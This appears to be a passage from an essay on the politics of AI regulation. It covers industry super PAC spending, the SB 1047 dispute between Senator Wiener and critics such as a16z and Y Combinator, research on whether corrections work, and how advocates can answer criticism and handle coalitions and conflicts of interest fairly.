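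Hashim concluded that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Still, a few winners had made AI regulation part of their campaigns. Manny Rutinel won a House seat in Colorado after running on his support for state AI laws, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won one in San Francisco. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House had called "unfixable", attacked AI super PACs during his campaign and won his state senate race. These cases show that candidates can win while supporting AI safety bills, but they don't show that the support helped.

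### Fear, access and the laws themselves

The spending may be meant more to influence other politicians than to elect particular people. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that it is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future warns legislators that they will become targets if they regulate AI without consulting the industry, and Public First tells them it will defend those who do.

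Members of Congress kept proposing strong AI bills after Bores lost, so the industry's message did not deter all of them. It could still have led some to soften a clause or avoid the subject. Hashim expects legislators to fear the industry's groups less after November. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. But Leading the Future ended the cycle with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028.

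Donors may also get a hearing from legislators. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted by *Obsolete*, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If he is right, one executive's donation has affected what legislators think OpenAI as a whole wants, even while the company publicly took other positions. This is one insider's impression, but it fits the survey in which many senior congressional aides seemed to have gained a new perspective from talking to a donor.

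The industry's clearest legislative goal was federal preemption of state AI laws. Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for it in 2025, but Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026, and none of the three serious frontier AI bills would now override stronger state laws. By the summer, the two groups were endorsing some of the state laws they had wanted to replace. *Transformer* notes that OpenAI had made a similar change first, while another group backed by a16z still opposed the same laws. Donors may therefore have influenced the two groups' position more than the groups' advertisements influenced Congress.

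The money may have delayed or weakened bills in ways nobody has recorded. To find out, a researcher would have to ask legislators about bills they decided not to introduce, and few would readily admit that a super PAC had scared them off.

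## How can advocates answer criticism fairly?

A fair answer admits what the critic got right and corrects the rest by quoting the bill. In experiments, corrections usually improve people's factual beliefs but have much less effect on which side they support. The best-known attempt in the debate over SB 1047 is Senator Wiener's open letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) of 1 July 2024. He was right that developers could not go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, but he also called some predictions false and misdescribed a clause of his own bill.

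### A procedure for either side

Supporters and opponents of a bill can follow the same steps.

1. Find the version of the bill that the critic read. Y Combinator released its letter on 21 June 2024, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Legislators had rewritten the shutdown clause the day before, so the letter's authors had probably worked from the older text.
2. Decide whether the point concerns the text, its interpretation, a prediction or values. A quotation from the bill can settle only the first. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection offered "to set the record straight" by declaring that SB 1047's requirements "are not onerous". That is a judgement about how much burden is acceptable.
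3. State the point in words the critic would accept. Dean Ball and AIPI had to do this for each other when they wrote a poll question together. "Executives would have to swear to guesses about risk" would probably pass, but "opponents want no rules" would not.
4. Concede what is right before starting the rebuttal. In August 2024 Mozilla and two other open-source organisations told Wiener that they shared his goals and appreciated his team's willingness to talk, and then explained what they wanted him to change.
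5. Where the point is wrong, quote the clause, with its section number and the date of the text. Readers can then check the answer without having to trust either side.
6. If the wording is unclear, amend it. Opponents can help by drafting the amendment they want. SB 53 bans developers from making false statements about risk, and legislators exempted reasonable statements made in good faith, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in 2025. That answers a worry much like the one about perjury in SB 1047.
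7. Choose the audience that needs the answer. In Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, the senator told Representative Zoe Lofgren that he first heard of her concerns when his staff received her letter. By then he had spent weeks answering investors.
8. Disclose interests. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers, although it presented this as a source of insight and not as a reason for caution.
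9. Correct one's own side. In the same letter, a16z accepted that perjury requires purposeful conduct, which contradicts Y Combinator's claim about jail, but it did not mention that claim.

Predictions are the hardest criticisms to answer because answering them takes evidence from outside the bill. Astral Codex Ten used share prices to test the prediction that SB 1047 would devastate the AI industry. The day before Newsom's veto, prediction markets put the bill's chance of becoming law at 33%. If the law would have cut a company's value by some percentage, the veto should have raised its share price by about a third of that percentage. After the veto, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the NASDAQ index.

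This is good evidence that investors did not expect a disaster for large companies. It can't rule out moderate harm, because a 3% loss would have appeared as a rise of only 1%, which is hard to tell from an ordinary day's trading. It is also only indirect evidence about startups, which have no listed shares.

### Wiener's letter to Y Combinator and a16z

Wiener had already tried a gentler approach in an open letter to the AI community on 20 May (Wiener, 2024). He told readers that, above all, he was eager to work with them to improve the bill. He distinguished "thoughtful, good faith concerns" from inaccurate claims and announced plans for a town hall. Transformer reported that he promised several amendments there.

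Wiener's July letter was harsher. He addressed it to the leaders of the two firms but wrote that he had to correct the record for "startup founders and others", who were probably his main audience. He praised both firms, summarised the bill, answered their claims under four headings and asked for detailed proposals, which he said neither firm had sent.

The passage on jail is the best part of the letter. Wiener quoted Y Combinator's sentence, explained that perjury requires an intentional lie, and listed things that are not perjury, such as incorrect predictions about a model's performance. Brookings later quoted this list in its own correction.

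The letter is weaker elsewhere because Wiener used "false" or "inaccurate" for claims of very different kinds.

| Critics' claim | Kind of claim | Wiener's answer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | Text | Perjury requires an intentional lie | Correct |
| The bill creates new liability | Text | The attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe | Wrong about his own bill |
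| Companies will leave California | Prediction | Moving won't help, because the bill covers any developer doing business in the state | The text did not say this clearly |
| The shutdown duty could amount to a ban on open-source AI | Interpretation and prediction | The duty ends once a model leaves the developer's possession | Probably the intention, but the wording was ambiguous |
| The computing threshold may not track risk | Judgement about policy | He understands the concern, and a regulator could update the threshold | A fair answer under the heading "Inaccurate claims" |

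The 3 July version of the bill, dated two days after Wiener's letter, shows his mistake about lawsuits. It allowed a civil penalty for any violation from 2026 onwards, and required harm or an imminent threat only for orders to shut down or delete a model. A developer that skipped its safety assessment could therefore have been fined even if nothing had gone wrong.

He also argued that the bill would create much narrower liability than existing law, under which anyone harmed by a model can already sue. On 2 August, a16z replied that contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for financial losses, and that SB 1047 would add large fines and shutdown orders. The firm was right that the bill added liability. But its point about contracts matters less for the disasters the bill was meant to prevent, since a person injured in a cyberattack on a hospital usually has no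 contract with the AI developer.

Wiener and a16z disagreed about whether developers could avoid the bill by leaving California. Wiener wrote that it would apply to any developer doing business in the state, as California's data privacy law does. According to a16z, nothing in the bill said so, and courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, so developers could escape by moving. The 3 July text supports a16z on the wording, because its definition of a developer is based on the model trained and does not mention California. A court might still have applied the law to a company that offered its model to Californians. The firm also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened interstate commerce too heavily, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies could avoid it by moving. An amendment stating which companies the bill covered would have been more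 useful than either side's letter.

Wiener's tone was uneven. He called the jail claim "categorically false", "irresponsible" and a "scare tactic", but also wrote that he deeply appreciated both firms' engagement. His claim that Miami and Austin "are not a thing" in frontier technology was unlikely to persuade anyone considering a move there. In its reply, a16z objected to being characterised as "fearmongers", a word he had not used. A few days after sending the letter, he told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". He was much more deferential to Lofgren in August, writing that he respected her expertise and "must respectfully disagree", though he also told her that some of her claims were factually inaccurate. He may have softened his tone less because he had learned from the earlier exchange than because she was a senior member of Congress from his own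 party.

He conceded little in the July letter. He accepted that the computing threshold might not capture future risks and that the bill's language could be improved, and he credited concerns about startups with prompting earlier amendments. But he offered no change to the perjury clause and did not discuss how executives could safely swear to estimates of risk, a problem that became a16z's main argument about the clause.

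Opponents kept making the disputed claims, though some became more accurate. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury but still maintained that the bill imposed criminal liability and covered startups. It also cited the bill's definition of a shutdown, under which only derivatives had to be under a developer's control for the duty to apply. On this point the firm followed the text more closely than Wiener did. The NVCA, the venture capital trade group, was less careful, writing in August that developers would have to certify a model as "entirely free of potential hazards", even though the bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

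In a 7 August letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Wiener had an answer to the first concern but only a partial answer to the second. He doubted that any lab would give up a market as large as California, but Lofgren could point out that Meta had recently withheld an AI system from Europe.

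The letter therefore failed to end the dispute, but it may still have helped, since nobody knows how many founders it reassured or how far the jail claim would have spread without it. The August amendments did more to resolve the issue because they removed the criminal penalty. In THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener said the changes addressed "core concerns from industry leaders", although they did not include everything people had asked for. He let critics take some credit with that wording, which he had seldom done in his July letter.

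### What corrections achieve

Researchers once worried that corrections might backfire, but later and larger studies have mostly failed to find this effect. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) found that conservatives who read a correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired.

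Corrections usually make beliefs more accurate, at least for a while. For *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (2021), Porter and Wood ran experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs by about 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. But Carey, Guess and colleagues (2022) found that corrections of false claims about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada did not have lasting effects, even when people saw them repeatedly. Advocates who correct a claim months before a vote will probably need to correct it again closer to the vote.

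Corrections change attitudes much less than they change factual beliefs. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020) showed people a misleading claim about crime from Donald Trump's 2016 convention speech, and gave some of them a correction based on official statistics. The correction made beliefs about crime more accurate, including among Trump's supporters, but barely changed opinions of Trump. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) found a similar pattern for opinions about policy. Telling Americans the true size of the country's immigrant population, which many people overestimate, did little to change their views on immigration.

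Facts sometimes affect policy views. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, found that people were less keen to cut foreign aid after learning how small a share of the federal budget it takes. Perhaps they had objected to aid largely because they overestimated how much was spent on it. If so, correcting an error about an AI bill should persuade people who oppose the bill mainly because of that error. A founder who fears that SB 1047 covers her $1 million model may drop her opposition when she sees the threshold, but a critic who thinks that government should regulate only the uses of AI would still have the same reason to oppose the bill.

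Advocates also worry that repeating a false claim will spread it, since people tend to find familiar statements more believable. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) tested this in three experiments with 1,718 participants, using false claims that people were unlikely to have heard. A week later, people who had read a claim together with its correction did not generally believe it more than people who had read neither. Stating a claim once to correct it therefore seems safe. A headline that repeats the claim without the correction is riskier, because many people read only the headline.

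On X, volunteers can write Community Notes to correct posts, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, studied about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. Once a note appeared, a post received an estimated 46% fewer reposts than it would have without one. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposts expected without a note came before it appeared. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) had earlier found no clear sign that introducing Community Notes reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and they also attributed this to the delay in notes appearing.

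Community Notes may work better for claims about what an AI bill says than for predictions about its effects. Raters with opposing politics could agree that a bill has a $100 million threshold, because they can look it up, but they are less likely to agree on whether the bill would kill open-source AI. The Community Notes studies measured sharing, so they don't show whether readers believed the notes. None of the experiments on corrections described here concerned an AI bill, and their participants were mostly members of the public, not legislative staff.

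### One claim, two replies

Suppose that in early July 2024 someone posts that SB 1047 would send developers to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. A supporter of the bill could reply badly:

> That's a lie from billionaires who don't want any rules. Nobody is going to jail. SB 1047 has no criminal penalties and only applies to Big Tech. It only requires the common-sense safety testing these companies have already promised to do. Anyone who has read the bill knows this. If their AI is so safe, why are they scared of a test?

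A fairer reply is about as long:

> You're right that there's a criminal penalty. A senior executive must certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company has complied. But perjury in California means wilfully stating something you know is false, so failing to foresee a misuse isn't a crime. It's fair to worry about swearing to estimates of risk, and I'd support a good-faith clause. (Text of 3 July, section 22603(f). I work for one of the bill's sponsors.)

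The first reply answers one false statement with another, because the bill did have a criminal penalty. Anyone who finds the word "perjury" in the bill will have reason to distrust everything else the supporter writes. "Only applies to Big Tech" is also wrong, since the bill could have covered a well-funded startup. The supporter calls the claim a lie without knowing whether the critic misread the bill, and ends with a question about motives that is unrelated to the clause.

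The fair reply separates the true part of the claim from the false part and tells readers where to check. It also addresses the better argument about certificates, which a critic would probably raise next. Offering a good-faith clause gives the critic something to negotiate over. The suggestion was realistic because the California Legislature's 5 June text already contained such a clause for errors about exemptions.

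Answering fairly is risky here, because an opponent could quote the first sentence alone and report that the bill's own sponsors admit to criminal penalties. The supporter could reduce that risk by starting with "Only lying would be a crime" and conceding the rest in the next sentence. The reply would also have gone out of date on 15 August, when the committee replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one. Anyone who posted it after that would have misdescribed the bill in the critics' favour.

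Opponents can use the same method. If a supporter had written in July that SB 1047 contained no criminal penalties, a fair critic would have cited the perjury clause, added that honest mistakes were not perjury, and argued that the clause would still make executives too cautious.

### Whether to reply, and what to bring up

Most misleading posts about a bill reach few people, and a reply may bring them a larger audience. Replies also take time that an advocate could spend talking to committee staff. But if nobody answers a claim, a legislator's aide may assume that nobody can. A reasonable compromise is to answer a claim once someone legislators trust has repeated it or constituents start to mention it. In his May letter, Wiener answered a set of posts together without arguing with each author, which avoided sending readers to the worst ones.

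It is harder to judge when raising a critic's financial interest is fair. Disclosure helps readers decide whom to trust, as with Fei-Fei Li's op-ed. But an accusation about money easily replaces an answer to the argument, and people tend to make such accusations only against opponents. An Astral Codex Ten article calls those who raised a conflict of interest against one of the bill's supporters "trolls", yet asks whether Nancy Pelosi's AI investments influenced her opposition to the bill, without evidence that they did. It is fairer to answer the argument first, mention only interests on record, and disclose comparable interests on one's own side.

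Stories raise a similar problem, because a single vivid case can't show how often such cases occur, and the bill may not address it. Advocates still have good reason to use stories, since one attracted about as much interest as a fact sheet in the field experiment with state legislative offices. The break-in at Hugging Face is a true story, but advocates who use it to promote the AI Kill Switch Act should mention that the bill's reporting rule might not cover an incident that began inside a test. Opponents who tell the story of a startup that left California should check that it left because of regulation.

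### Allies with different motives

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its supporters argued about whom to work with next. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, asked on X whether people worried about human extinction should join a "popular front" with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Together they could back one large bill that dealt with all their concerns.

Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, warned AI safety advocates against allying with people who like anything that "hurts AI". His example was the more than one hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA who had supported the bill. He thought they knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some dismissed it. Ball considered the safety movement broadly in favour of technology and feared that such alliances would turn it into "just another generic left-wing cause", though he admitted that the strategy might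 work. He suggested instead breaking SB 1047 into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules, and seeking agreement on each.

Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, replied that coalition members don't have to agree on everything, and compared the proposed alliance to the one that defeated Nazi Germany. He also doubted that Ball had much to offer. He argued that supporters had already weakened SB 1047 considerably, that the large companies had ignored the concessions, and that Ball would have to show that some group of opponents would accept a slightly weaker bill. Alexander proposed comparing the deals offered by Ball's side and by the left, and taking the better one.

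Alexander was encouraged that socialist magazines had covered the bill fairly. He acknowledges in a footnote that one of his two examples is weaker than it looks, because Garrison Lovely, who wrote the article, was an effective altruist.

Later events give both Ball and Alexander some support. SB 53 combined whistleblower protections with transparency rules, much as Ball had suggested, and Newsom signed it. But a group backed by a16z was still opposing state laws of this kind in 2026, which fits Alexander's doubt that smaller bills would satisfy the strongest opponents. Unions, consumer advocates and many state legislators had different reasons for opposing the federal freeze on state AI laws that year, but they wanted the same clause removed, so they could work together without pretending to share a motive.

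A coalition misleads the public when its members let people misunderstand what a bill does. Alexander writes that SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom made the union sound mainly worried about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs. SB 1047 would have done little about either. Its sponsors could fairly accept the union's support, but they should not have let actors believe that the bill would protect their voices. Opponents also mislead the public if they accept help from a company that objects to one clause and then present that company as opposed to all regulation.

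### Giving up an interest

Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, held equity in Gray Swan, an AI safety company, when the centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Critics called this a conflict of interest, since a law that required safety tests and audits might bring such a company more customers. Hendrycks chose to give up the equity during the fight over the bill.

Alexander wrote that Hendrycks gave away about $20 million in AI company equity. He then explained in a footnote that the Gray Swan stake was worth nowhere near that much, and that the $20 million was equity in Musk's company xAI, which Hendrycks says he turned down. Alexander corrected his own side, but he left the original claim in the main text, which more people will read, so most readers can still come away with the wrong figure.

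Giving up a stake costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a statement of good intentions. It can also move the argument back to the bill. But it may look like an admission that the interest had made the person's arguments wrong, and critics can always find another interest. Hendrycks was still an adviser to xAI, which supported the bill, and his centre had received money from Open Philanthropy. If every advocate had to be free of such ties, legislators would lose much of the available expertise, because many people who understand frontier models work for companies that build or test them.

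No public evidence shows that Hendrycks's decision changed any opponent's mind. Alexander credits him with a reputation for being "incorruptible", but Alexander already supported the bill. Giving up a stake makes most sense when a bill would directly create business for a company that one of its main advocates partly owns, as critics argued this one would. A venture capital firm can't do the same without giving up its business, so the most critics can reasonably ask of a16z is to disclose its investments whenever it or someone it funds argues about a bill.
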